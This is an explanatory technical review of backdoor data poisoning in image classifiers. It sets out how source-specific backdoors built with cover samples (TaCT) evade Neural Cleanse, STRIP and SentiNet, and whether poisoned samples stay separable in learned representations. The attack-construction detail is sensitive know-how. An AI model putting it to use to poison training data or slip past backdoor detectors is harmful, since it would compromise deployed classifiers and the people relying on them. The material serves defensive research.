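# Source-specific backdoors and why their poisoned samples are hard to separate in representation space

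## Backdoor poisoning and the representations a classifier learns

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that makes a machine-learning classifier give an attacker's chosen label to inputs carrying a particular pattern, called the trigger, while handling other inputs normally. An attacker can plant one without direct access to the classifier by adding mislabelled examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. Many detection methods rely on the assumption that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the trained network's internal representations. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Demon in the Variant* that this assumption fails for source-specific backdoors, whose trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. How widely their argument applies depends on which representations are examined and why poisoned examples would be separated in them.

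### A poisoned traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise traffic signs and gets some of its photographs from an outside supplier. Someone at the supplier photographs stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and labels the pictures "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, each mislabelled picture is a poisoned sample, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give triggered inputs. When the company trains on all its photographs, thousands of ordinary stop signs are still labelled "stop", so the network can fit the poisoned samples only by using the sticker or by memorising them one by one.

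Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built nearly this system, a detector for three kinds of US road sign. Their backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, the trigger, as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would have noticed nothing wrong. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

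The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, showed that an attacker doesn't need that control. Its attacker knew nothing about the model or the other training data, and added around 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

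### What each side can see and do

The relevant attacker here is a weaker one, who can edit part of the training data, including the labels, but does not control the training. Tang and colleagues otherwise assume a fairly well-informed attacker, who knows the network's architecture and training settings and may also know the defence, but does not know the trained parameters or the data from other suppliers.

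The defender can inspect the whole training set and the trained network, including its internal activations, but doesn't know which samples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target. Many defences also assume the defender has a small reference set of samples known to be clean. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call this a standard assumption in *SoK*, their review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Tang and colleagues varied the size of their clean set from 10% of the training set's size down to 1%. The assumption is still substantial, because a company that could vouch for a large clean set would have less need of the untrusted supplier.

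This account does not cover clean-label poisoning or attacks that edit the weights of a finished model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clean-label poisoning, in which the altered images keep plausible labels, from poisoning that mislabels them.

### The representation

Most classifiers of this type have the form

$$F(x) = \text{softmax}(L(R(x))).$$

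Here $x$ is the input image and $R(x)$, its representation, is the output of the next-to-last layer, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer, $L$, is linear. For each class $c$, it has one row of weights $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$, and computes the score $w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c$. Softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the largest number.

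All the complicated computation happens in $R$, and $L$ only divides the space of representations into regions with flat boundaries. Two images can therefore receive the same label with the same confidence even if their representations are far apart. For example, a toy network might have two classes, represent each image as two numbers, and give the speed-limit class a score that exceeds the stop score by exactly the first number. Images at (3, 0) and (3, 7) then get identical outputs. If genuine speed-limit signs sit near the first point and stickered stop signs near the second, the two groups can't be told apart by the network's outputs, but the gap between them is easy to see in $R(x)$.

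Raw pixels are a poor substitute for a classifier's learned representations when separating poisoned images from clean ones. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned a set of handwritten digits and sorted the images under each label into two groups. Grouping by pixels separated poisoned from clean images with 58.6% accuracy, compared with close to 100% when grouping by last-hidden-layer representations.

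### Why training pulls samples with one label together

Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label on file. For a sample with label $t$, one can work out which way $R(x)$ would have to move to lower that loss fastest. The direction is

$$w_t - \sum_c p_c\, w_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network currently gives to class $c$. In words: towards the weights of the labelled class, and away from the average of all the classes' weights, with each class counting in proportion to its current probability. What the picture really shows does not enter the expression except through those probabilities. A stickered stop sign filed as a speed limit gets the same kind of push as a genuine speed-limit sign.

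If training runs long enough, the pushes add up to something quite striking. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after the error on the training set had effectively reached zero, at which point the loss can still fall. Across seven image datasets and three families of network, the representations of each class shrank towards their class mean. They call this neural collapse. Its first property, variability collapse, is that the within-class covariance

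$$\Sigma_W = \text{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$$

tends to zero, where $h_{i,c}$ is the representation of the $i$-th sample labelled $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the mean for that label.

If a sample's representation depended only on its training label, poisoned samples should land on the same point as the target class's own samples, and a defender who inspects representations would have no way to tell them apart.

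Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the images in pixel space with their representations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. In pixel space, the triggered images lay among the clean images of their true class. In the representation space, triggered images from all nine other classes had moved into one compact region near the target class. However, the evidence is mostly two-dimensional projections, and it shows only that the triggered images are near the target class. Granziol did not quantify how much the remaining deviation matters for the theory.

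Other measurements suggest that poison interferes with the collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that compares the spread within classes to the spread between class means, where zero means complete collapse. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the score was 0.16 for a clean network, 1.35 with 5% of the data poisoned and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10 there was no significant difference. The paper also reports a weaker collapse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but its table shows no clear trend, with scores of 0.89 for the clean network, 0.92 at 1% poison and 0.88 at 5%. Because the score averages over every class, a high value could mean that the target class has split in two or that all the classes have spread out slightly.

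It seems safest to treat neural collapse as a tendency that training may not complete. The same parameters produce every representation, so the network cannot place each image independently wherever would minimize the loss. For example, a stop sign with a trigger sticker looks almost exactly like an ordinary stop sign, but training pulls their representations towards different class means. Papyan and colleagues also trained for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data) on balanced classes without data augmentation, and stopping sooner will leave the clusters looser. The tight clusters are also made up of training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse fails on test data for a standard network on CIFAR-10. The representation of a triggered image that arrives after deployment therefore need not be close to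 those of the poisoned training samples.

### Two populations under one label

Defenders usually search the training set one label at a time because labels strongly influence the representations a classifier learns. Across the whole set, the biggest differences between representations are between classes, so any method that looks for groups will mostly find the classes themselves, such as stop signs and speed limits. Within the single label "speed limit", the remaining differences come from the ordinary variety of speed-limit signs and whatever the attacker added.

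Poisoned images make up a larger share of the class they are labelled as than of the whole training set. Suppose the company has 20,000 clean images, including 1,000 speed-limit signs, and the attacker adds 100 stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The poisoned images make up 0.5% of the whole set but about 9% of the images with that label.

Why should those 100 images form a group of their own? Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that the network gives the two kinds of image the same label on different grounds. A genuine speed-limit sign has the features of speed-limit signs. A poisoned one has the features of a stop sign together with a sticker, and the difference should leave a mark on the representation. Tang and colleagues put the same picture in symbols. In a clean class $t$, each representation is $r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$, a class centre plus some variation due to lighting,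 angle and so on. In the target class there are two centres:

$$r_i = \delta_i\,\mu_1 + (1-\delta_i)\,\mu_2 + \varepsilon,$$

with $\delta_i = 1$ for the class's own samples and $\delta_i = 0$ for the poisoned ones. Whether a defender can find the poison within the class then comes down to how far apart $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are, compared with the size and shape of $\varepsilon$. If the gap is large, almost any method will do. If the variation swamps it, the two populations are still there, but a defender would need to know a good deal about $\varepsilon$ to pull them apart.

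### Measuring attacks and detectors

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Abbasi and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $T$ adds the trigger. Their formula runs over the whole test set, which suits a backdoor meant for every class. For one meant only for stop signs, the attack success rate should count stickered stop signs alone. The share of stickered signs from the other non-target classes that still come out as "speed limit" is then a separate number, the leakage rate. Pooling the two would make a precise backdoor look like a feeble one.

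For a detector, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags by mistake. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how many items of each kind there are. Even with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, a detector run over all 20,100 images in the example flags 95 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones.

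The silhouette score measures how well a division into groups fits the data. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the score of the whole division is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. Two small cases, with points on a line:

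- Groups {0, 1} and {5, 6}: the outer points score (5.5 − 1)/5.5 ≈ 0.82 and the inner ones (4.5 − 1)/4.5 ≈ 0.78, an average of about 0.80.
- Groups {0, 2} and {3, 5}: the outer points score (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 and the inner ones (2 − 2)/2 = 0, an average of 0.25.

Defenders want such a score because k-means, the usual grouping algorithm, returns two groups when set to find two, whether or not the data is poisoned. Real scores are much lower than 0.80. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggested treating a class as poisoned above a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. None of their clean classes scored above 0.11, but two of their poisoned ones scored 0.10 and 0.09, so the margin was thin even in their own results. A high score also does not prove poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies backdoors that nobody planted, reports that many clean sets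 of images scored higher than sets that included triggered ones.

### Which sample, which class, which model

A detector can test whether a single image is poisoned, whether a class such as "speed limit" contains poisoned samples, or whether a whole model has a backdoor. Tang and colleagues aim to do all three. They test models and classes offline, with the data in one batch, and incoming images online, one at a time.

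A defender who flags a class can discard the smaller of its two groups or reject the whole model. But the error rate for flagging classes does not apply to these further decisions. For example, suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of clean classes, and a defender rejects any model with at least one flagged class. With 43 classes and independent errors, the defender would reject about 35% of clean models ($1 - 0.99^{43} \approx 0.35$).

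A defender who correctly flags the class "speed limit" as poisoned may still be unable to tell which images to delete, and deleting most of the poisoned images may not be enough. If an attacker plants 500 samples and the detector catches 90% of them, 50 stay in the training set, about as many as Chen, Liu and colleagues needed for their face-recognition backdoor.

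## Source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors

Suppose the company has trained its network on the stickered stop signs, and someone puts the same yellow sticker on a yield sign. If the network labels the yield sign "speed limit" too, the sticker works on any sign, and Tang and colleagues call the backdoor source-agnostic. If the network still outputs "yield", the sticker works only on stop signs, and they call the backdoor source-specific.

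### Defining the two kinds

Fix a target class $t$, and for every other class $k$ write

$$p_k = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = t \mid x \text{ belongs to class } k\big]$$

for the probability that an image of class $k$ receives the target label once it carries the trigger. A backdoor is source-agnostic if $p_k$ is high for every $k$. It is source-specific if $p_k$ is high for the classes in some set $S$, the source classes, and low for all the others.

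The difference between source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors is one of degree, since there are no agreed cut-offs for "high" and "low". The attack success rate is the average of $p_k$ over the source classes, and the leakage rate is the average over the remaining classes. Both rates are needed to describe a backdoor, because either kind could have a success rate of 99% on stop signs, and a network with no backdoor could also have a leakage rate of zero.

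Even the pair of numbers hides differences between classes, because leakage is an average. In a network with 43 classes and one source class, a leakage rate of 5% could mean that signs from each of the other 41 non-target classes are classified as the target 5% of the time. It could also mean that two of those classes are always classified as the target and the rest never are, in which case the backdoor has three source classes, even if the attacker intended only one.

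An attacker may want to restrict a backdoor to certain source classes. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies one corrupt administrator as the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but identifies everyone else correctly even if they wear it. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) add a practical reason. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, a source-agnostic backdoor will also fire for ordinary users who wear similar glasses, and repeated misidentifications may lead someone to investigate.

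### When all the poisoned samples come from one class

The backdoor in the traffic-sign example need not be specific to stop signs, even though every poisoned sample is a stop sign. Both "a sticker on a stop sign means speed limit" and "a sticker means speed limit" fit the training data. The training set contains no stickers on anything except stop signs, so the two rules agree on every training image, and nothing in the data favours the narrower one.

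Tang and colleagues ran this experiment on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. They took 200 images from a single source class, 0.5% of the training data, pasted a small box on each as the trigger, and labelled them all as the target class. Averaged over five repetitions, the trained network gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from the source class and 54.6% of triggered images from all classes together. The source class makes up little of that larger pool, so the leakage rate must have been about 53% if the classes were of similar size.

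They then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, and the network put 98.7% of these in the target class. This is the more informative result because the images contain no features of the source class, so the trigger alone was enough.

The trigger worked better on meaningless backgrounds than on real traffic signs, probably because the target class competes with other classes for the highest score. On a triggered yield sign, the trigger raises the target's score, but the sign's shape raises the score for "yield", which is sometimes higher. A random background provides little evidence for any other class.

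The backdoor works on more images when the poisoned samples come from more classes. With 400 poisoned images from one class, the network classified 56.7% of all triggered images as the target class, compared with 69.6% when the 400 came from two classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, it did so for 67.1% when they came from one class and 95.8% when they came from ten. Increasing the number of poisoned images from one class from 400 to 2,000 therefore raised the rate by only 10.4 percentage points.

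The one-class backdoor is therefore an intermediate case. Tang and colleagues count it as source-agnostic, which is reasonable if the term means that the trigger doesn't need source-class features, but a bit generous if it means that the trigger works reliably on a randomly chosen sign.

### What cover samples change

To make a backdoor clearly source-specific, Tang and colleagues added a second group of images to the training data. These cover samples carry the trigger, come from outside the source classes, and keep their correct labels. In the running example, they would be photographs of yield signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "yield". The rule "a sticker means speed limit" misclassifies all of them, while the rule that requires both a sticker and a stop sign still fits all the training data. The attack that uses both poisoned samples and cover samples is called the targeted contamination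 attack, or TaCT.

A small number of cover samples removes most of the leakage. Tang and colleagues kept the poisoned images at 2% of the GTSRB training data, about 800 images from one class, and varied the share of cover images. With cover images at 0.1% of the data, or about 40 correctly labelled images, the success rate was 97.0% and the leakage rate 12.1%. Without cover samples, poisoning 1.5% of the data from one class sent 59.9% of all triggered images to the target, and poisoning 2.5% sent 63.2%. Leakage fell further to 4.8% at 0.6% cover images and then levelled off, ending at 4.7% at 1%. The success rate stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% throughout, with no clear trend.

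The poisoned samples came from a single class in both experiments, so it was the cover samples that made the backdoor source-specific. More precisely, the backdoor depends on the contrast between triggered images of the source class, which have the target label, and triggered images of other classes, which have their correct labels. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes a different attack that also uses correctly labelled triggered images but draws them at random from all classes. That attack has no source class, so finding such images in a training set does not prove that a backdoor is source-specific.

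The cover samples need not come from every class. When Tang and colleagues tested detectors against TaCT, they used cover images from only two of the 43 classes in GTSRB and three of the ten in CIFAR-10. A network could in principle fit such data by treating only those classes as exceptions and classifying every other triggered image as the target class. If the leakage in those runs was near 5%, the network must instead have generalized the exception to the 39 or so GTSRB classes that had no triggered images in training.

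Other measurements show a less clear separation. Wang, Gao and colleagues built a plain source-specific backdoor as a baseline, using poisoned and cover samples, and averaged six runs with randomly chosen classes. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on GTSRB with 15.1% leakage, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 with 13.7% leakage, and 97.2% on handwritten digits with 5.6% leakage. On a face-recognition task, with leakage held at zero, it succeeded only 48.7% of the time. On CIFAR-10, more cover samples lowered both rates and more poisoned samples raised both, so there is a trade-off between high success and low leakage. Their networks and proportions of poison differ from those of Tang and colleagues, and it isn't clear which difference accounts for the higher leakage on GTSRB.

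The measured backdoors fall along a range:

| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ten source classes, no cover samples | 99.4% | about 95% |
| Traffic signs, one source class, no cover samples | 99.6% | about 53% |
| Traffic signs, *CASSOCK* baseline | 93.4% | 15.1% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT with 0.1% cover samples | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT with 1% cover samples | 98.0% | 4.7% |
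| Faces, *CASSOCK* baseline | 48.7% | 0% |

The leakage rates in the first two rows are estimated from the pooled rates, assuming all 43 classes are the same size.

### Related attacks and confusing names

A sample-specific trigger has a pattern that changes from image to image, such as faint noise that a program computes separately for each photograph. Abad and colleagues also call such triggers dynamic. "Sample-specific" describes the form of the trigger, not the classes it works on, so a backdoor with sample-specific triggers can be source-agnostic. The terms are also easy to confuse because *CASSOCK* shortens "source-specific backdoor attack" to SSBA, which could equally stand for "sample-specific backdoor attack".

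In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. The trigger might turn every handwritten 1 into a 2, every 2 into a 3, and so on. The attack causes errors in every class, so it is not source-specific in the usual sense. But only one class has a high $p_k$ for any given target, so a detector that looks for a trigger sending everything to the same label will also have trouble with this attack.

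*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tests a clean-label attack in which the attacker slightly perturbs images from a single class, often the target class, and adds a small patch without changing the labels. This is another backdoor meant to work on any image with the patch, even though the poisoned samples all come from one class.

Triggerless poisoning has no $p_k$ to measure. In the feature-collision attack, which Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested, the attacker alters training images so that the network misclassifies one particular test image, without needing to change that image. Zhu, Ning and colleagues call attacks of this type "sample-targeted backdoors", although there is no trigger. In this literature, "target" means the image the attacker wants misclassified, not a label.

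Source-specific backdoors are also called "partial backdoors". *Isolate Trigger* (2025) traces the concept to the paper that introduced Neural Cleanse, a detector discussed below. "Collateral damage" refers to the errors measured by the leakage rate, which the attacker did not need. The attacker has reason to keep these errors few, since each one could lead someone to notice the backdoor.

Terminology is inconsistent across papers, so it helps to check each one's definitions. In the background section of their review, Abad and colleagues call both kinds of backdoor "source-agnostic", including the kind whose trigger works only on a specific class. This is presumably a slip. In the same passage, they base the distinction on how the attacker chooses which samples to poison, the criterion that fails in the GTSRB experiment. Wang, Gao and colleagues call leakage the "false positive rate", so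 a low value in their paper indicates a precise attack, not a detector that flags few clean items.

### Tests that ask whether a trigger works on any input

Several early detectors rely on a source-agnostic definition of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor as a pattern that sends arbitrary inputs to the same target label. So for each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that makes the network output that label when added to images from all other classes. Each result is a candidate trigger, and the defender flags any label whose candidate is unusually small compared with the others.

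The reasoning behind it is short. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the size of the smallest change that moves images from every class to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of the real trigger. If the trigger works on everything, then it is itself one such change for the target label $t$, and so

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The second inequality is expected to hold because triggers tend to be small and moving every class to an ordinary label should take a large change. With a source-specific backdoor, the first inequality no longer follows, because the trigger moves only the source class $s$ and so guarantees only that $\delta_{s\to t} \le |T|$. Moving every class takes at least as large a change as moving one, so $\delta_{\forall\to t} \ge \delta_{s\to t}$. This gives a lower bound on the quantity Neural Cleanse measures, but detection requires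 an upper bound.

Tang and colleagues tested the original code on 1,376 GTSRB networks with TaCT backdoors, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 triggers per class. At the standard threshold, it flagged 89 target classes, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 clean classes, or 5.4% of them. Its precision, the share of flagged classes that were targets, was therefore 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for picking classes at random. A target class was hardly more likely to be flagged than a clean one.

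*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports the same failure on a smaller scale. The backdoor in that test had one source class and targeted class 7, but Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2.

Neural Cleanse fails gradually, as the definition would suggest. Tang and colleagues ran it on five networks whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. It found smaller candidate triggers for the target class when the real trigger worked on more images. When the share reached 50%, the candidate was small enough to count as an outlier. By that standard, the one-class backdoor without cover samples, whose trigger worked on 54.6% of images, would be barely detectable.

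Wang, Yao and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes. A defender can respond by searching over pairs of classes for a small change that moves only class $s$ to class $t$. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a defence that searches every such pair. With 43 classes, this takes 1,806 searches, compared with 43 for Neural Cleanse. According to Tang and colleagues, the Neural Cleanse paper suggested a faster scheme that needs on the order of $N \log_2 N$ rounds for $N$ classes, or about 230 here, but they argue that the detector misses TaCT too often for this scheme to work.

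Searching by pairs helps. Wang, Gao and colleagues extended Neural Cleanse in this way and detected 41% of the networks with their baseline backdoor on CIFAR-10 and 46% on GTSRB. They assumed the defender already knew that any backdoor would be source-specific, and they gave no false positive rate with these figures, so it is hard to say how useful the extended test would be in practice. Similar classes are a likely difficulty. A small change may turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign even in a clean network, so a few small candidates among 1,806 would not be surprising.

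STRIP tests each image as it arrives. The defender blends the image with several randomly chosen clean ones and measures the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ of the network's predicted probabilities. An ordinary stop sign blended with other signs should give high-entropy predictions. If the image has a source-agnostic trigger, the network keeps predicting the target label with confidence, so the defender can detect the image by its low entropy.

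Under TaCT, the trigger works only with the features of the source class, and STRIP damages those features when it blends images. On GTSRB, with the threshold set to catch 95% of triggered images, STRIP wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean images when the backdoor was source-agnostic and 75.4% when it was source-specific.

STRIP did better on CIFAR-10, where the false positive rate under TaCT was 21.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. The source features are most likely to survive blending when the blended-in image also belongs to the source class. If these images come evenly from all classes, one in ten will belong to the source class on CIFAR-10, but only one in 43 on GTSRB. To test this explanation, they drew all the blended-in images from the source class, which gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage. The false positive rate dropped to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and to 54.2%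 on GTSRB. Knowing the source class therefore helps, but STRIP still rejects more than half of all ordinary traffic signs, which makes it useless as a filter. They attribute the remaining errors to the loss of some class features even when two images of the same class are blended.

SentiNet takes the part of an image that most influenced its classification, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often their predicted labels change. It also pastes inert noise in the same place to check whether covering that area is enough to lower the network's confidence. If the image part changes many labels and confidence stays high with the noise, that part is probably a trigger.

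Here too Tang and colleagues made the defender's job easier by assuming that SentiNet had already found the exact trigger. At 95% detection on GTSRB, SentiNet still wrongly flagged 82.6% of clean images, compared with 0.08% for a source-agnostic backdoor. Finding the trigger isn't enough because pasting it onto clean images changes few of their labels. If the images come evenly from the 42 classes other than the target, and the trigger works on 98% of the source class and 4.7% of the others, it changes about $(0.98 + 41 \times 0.047)/42 \approx 7\%$ of the labels to the target. A source-agnostic trigger would change nearly all of them. In principle the defender could count the changes class by class, and a single class at 98% would stand out. But a piece of an ordinary speed-limit sign might also change the labels of one or two similar classes, and it would take an experiment to find out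 whether the defender could tell the two cases apart.

The false positive rates at 95% detection, all from the comparison by Tang and colleagues, are as follows:

| Test | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, blending with source-class images only | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |
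| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

Neural Cleanse flags classes, while the other two flag images. Its false positive rate on GTSRB is 95%, the same as that of a detector that flagged 95% of everything at random. Its 9.4% rate on source-agnostic backdoors is also less impressive than it may look, since 9.4% of 42 clean classes is about four false alarms per network.

### Why failures at the output say nothing about representations

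All three tests in these experiments depended only on the network's output labels and probabilities. Two networks with the same outputs for every possible image would therefore get the same results, even if their internal representations were quite different.

Suppose the toy network from earlier also handled yield signs, and the sticker had no effect on them. SentiNet would then paste the sticker onto yield signs without changing their classification, and the bound behind Neural Cleanse would not hold. But the second number of the representation would still identify every stickered stop sign. A source-specific backdoor can therefore defeat tests of this type and still leave its poisoned samples completely separate from the clean ones.

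Tang and colleagues use "trigger dominance" to mean both that the trigger decides the label almost regardless of the rest of the image and that triggered images have distinctive representations. Their results with cover samples are good evidence that, under TaCT, the label no longer depends almost entirely on the trigger. They argue that the representations also stop being distinctive, because the network has to combine the trigger with the features it uses for ordinary classification, but that claim needs evidence from the representations themselves.

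## Why cover samples bring poisoned and clean representations closer

The argument that cover samples make representations less distinctive has five steps:

1. A source-agnostic trigger has to outweigh the evidence for every class.
2. The cheapest rule that does this uses the trigger alone, as a shortcut.
3. Poisoned samples therefore carry a strong signal that clean samples of the target class lack.
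4. Cover samples make the shortcut give wrong answers, so the network has to combine the trigger with features of the source class.
5. The trigger's signal weakens, and the poisoned samples end up closer to the clean ones.

Most of this reasoning comes from Tang and colleagues. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give a similar account, which they call heuristic, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, first circulated as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*.

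The need to outweigh other evidence follows from the form of the last layer. Networks' output labels are good evidence that the shortcut exists and that it disappears when training includes cover samples. The claims about representations rest largely on two-dimensional plots, and the idea that training finds the rule that is easiest to learn is an intuition.

### Outweighing the evidence for every class

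Let $x$ be an image of class $k$, and let $d_x = R(T(x)) - R(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes to its representation. Because the last layer is linear, the triggered image scores higher for the target class $t$ than for $k$ exactly when

$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot d_x > \big(w_k\cdot R(x) + b_k\big) - \big(w_t\cdot R(x) + b_t\big).$$

The right-hand side is class $k$'s lead over the target on the clean image. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 8 points on a clean stop sign, the sticker has to change the difference between the two scores by more than 8. A source-agnostic trigger must overturn the lead of every class, even on images that the network classifies very confidently, while a source-specific trigger must overturn the lead of the source class but not those of the other classes.

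Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured such a shift in a CIFAR-10 network with a source-agnostic patch trigger. They averaged $d_x$ over many images and moved the representations of 100 clean images along the resulting direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance that the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. A shift in the representation is therefore enough to activate the backdoor. About halfway along, the probabilities varied widely between images, which would make sense if the target class starts further behind for some images than for others. They also report that the direction raises the target's score a lot and has little effect on the other scores.

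However, the inequality does not determine where a triggered image is represented relative to the clean target images. A network could map every stop sign with a sticker to exactly where it maps ordinary speed-limit signs. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why trigger dominance in the outputs would make the representations unusual.

### The trigger as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data by using a feature with no real connection to what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, classifies triggers as such features. The attacker adds triggers to the data, which creates a correlation with the target label that doesn't exist in the real world.

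Networks plausibly learn triggers easily because a yellow sticker looks much the same in every picture, while stop signs vary with the light and the angle. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) reports that a network can memorise one small pattern that predicts a whole class, and suggests this is why a small share of poisoned data is enough for a backdoor. The paper also found such patterns in networks trained on ordinary data, so a network may be using one for the clean speed-limit signs as well.

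Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study the question in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points. The attacker shifts some points of one class by a trigger vector and gives them the other label. The classifier is

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The first term can only tilt a flat boundary. The squared term can detect whatever lies along a single direction $u$. If $u$ has no overlap with the trigger, the best value of $\beta$ is exactly zero and the squared term has no effect. If there is some overlap, the poisoned points make the best $\beta$ nonzero. Most of the analysis sets $u$ to the direction with the greatest overlap. When gradient descent trained $u$ along with the other parameters, the overlap was 0.6 to 0.95 of its maximum.

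So training in this model does build a trigger detector. When poisoned points become 100 times rarer, a purely linear classifier needs a trigger ten times stronger to learn the backdoor, but the classifier with the detector needs one only about three times stronger. However, the model has only two classes, so the source class is the only class other than the target, and a source-agnostic rule is the same as a source-specific one. The model also has no cover samples. It therefore supports the claim that networks learn to detect triggers, but doesn't show whether they ignore the source class when they do.

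The best evidence on that point is the one-class traffic-sign backdoor. Its trigger worked without any features of the source class, although the ordinary features of real signs often outweighed it.

The weak part of this step is the claim about which rule is simplest, because neither Tang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues say how to measure simplicity. When all the poisoned samples come from one class, a rule that uses both the trigger and source features fits the data as well as one that uses only the trigger, and by some measures it is simpler.

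### A signal that clean target samples lack

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoned samples separate from clean ones. The first is that, to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, the network learns a dominant signal for the sticker, strong enough to outweigh all other features, and only poisoned samples have it. The second is that the network learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut. It fits the poisoned samples with a rule about stickers and the clean ones with a rule about signs. These tasks are unrelated, so training does not push the two groups toward similar representations.

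They treat the two explanations as complementary, but the predictions differ. If a strong signal causes the separation, weakening the signal should reduce it. If the unrelated rules cause it, a gap could remain even with a modest signal, because a stickered stop sign still lacks the features the network uses to recognise speed-limit signs.

To illustrate the separation, Tang and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot representations along the two directions in which they varied most. In a clean network, triggered signs from two other classes were easy to separate from the ordinary signs of class 0. In a network with a source-agnostic backdoor that targeted class 0, the triggered signs from the two classes partly overlapped each other, as one would expect if the trigger mattered more than the sign. But they lay apart from the ordinary signs of class 0, although the network gave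 them all the same label. Qi and colleagues found similar gaps on CIFAR-10 for several kinds of attack, using t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

Neural collapse suggests that the gap between poisoned and clean representations should shrink as training continues. Granziol relies on this idea and treats triggered images as near copies of target-class images in representation space.

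*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) gives some support for this. The paper used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, to compare clean and poisoned test images with the centre of the target class at each layer. In the second half of the network, clean images approached the centre before poisoned ones did. But with the patch trigger of *BadNets*, the two groups were similarly close to the centre by the last feature layer, so that layer may be a poor place to look for the difference. Cosine similarity to a centre is also a crude measure, since two groups can make the same angle with the centre while lying on opposite sides of it.

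The difference also doesn't always appear in the same layers. *FLARE* (2024) studied all-to-all attacks and found that samples with a patch trigger were separate from clean ones in early and middle layers, but less so in deep ones. When the trigger slightly warped the image instead, most layers showed no clear separation.

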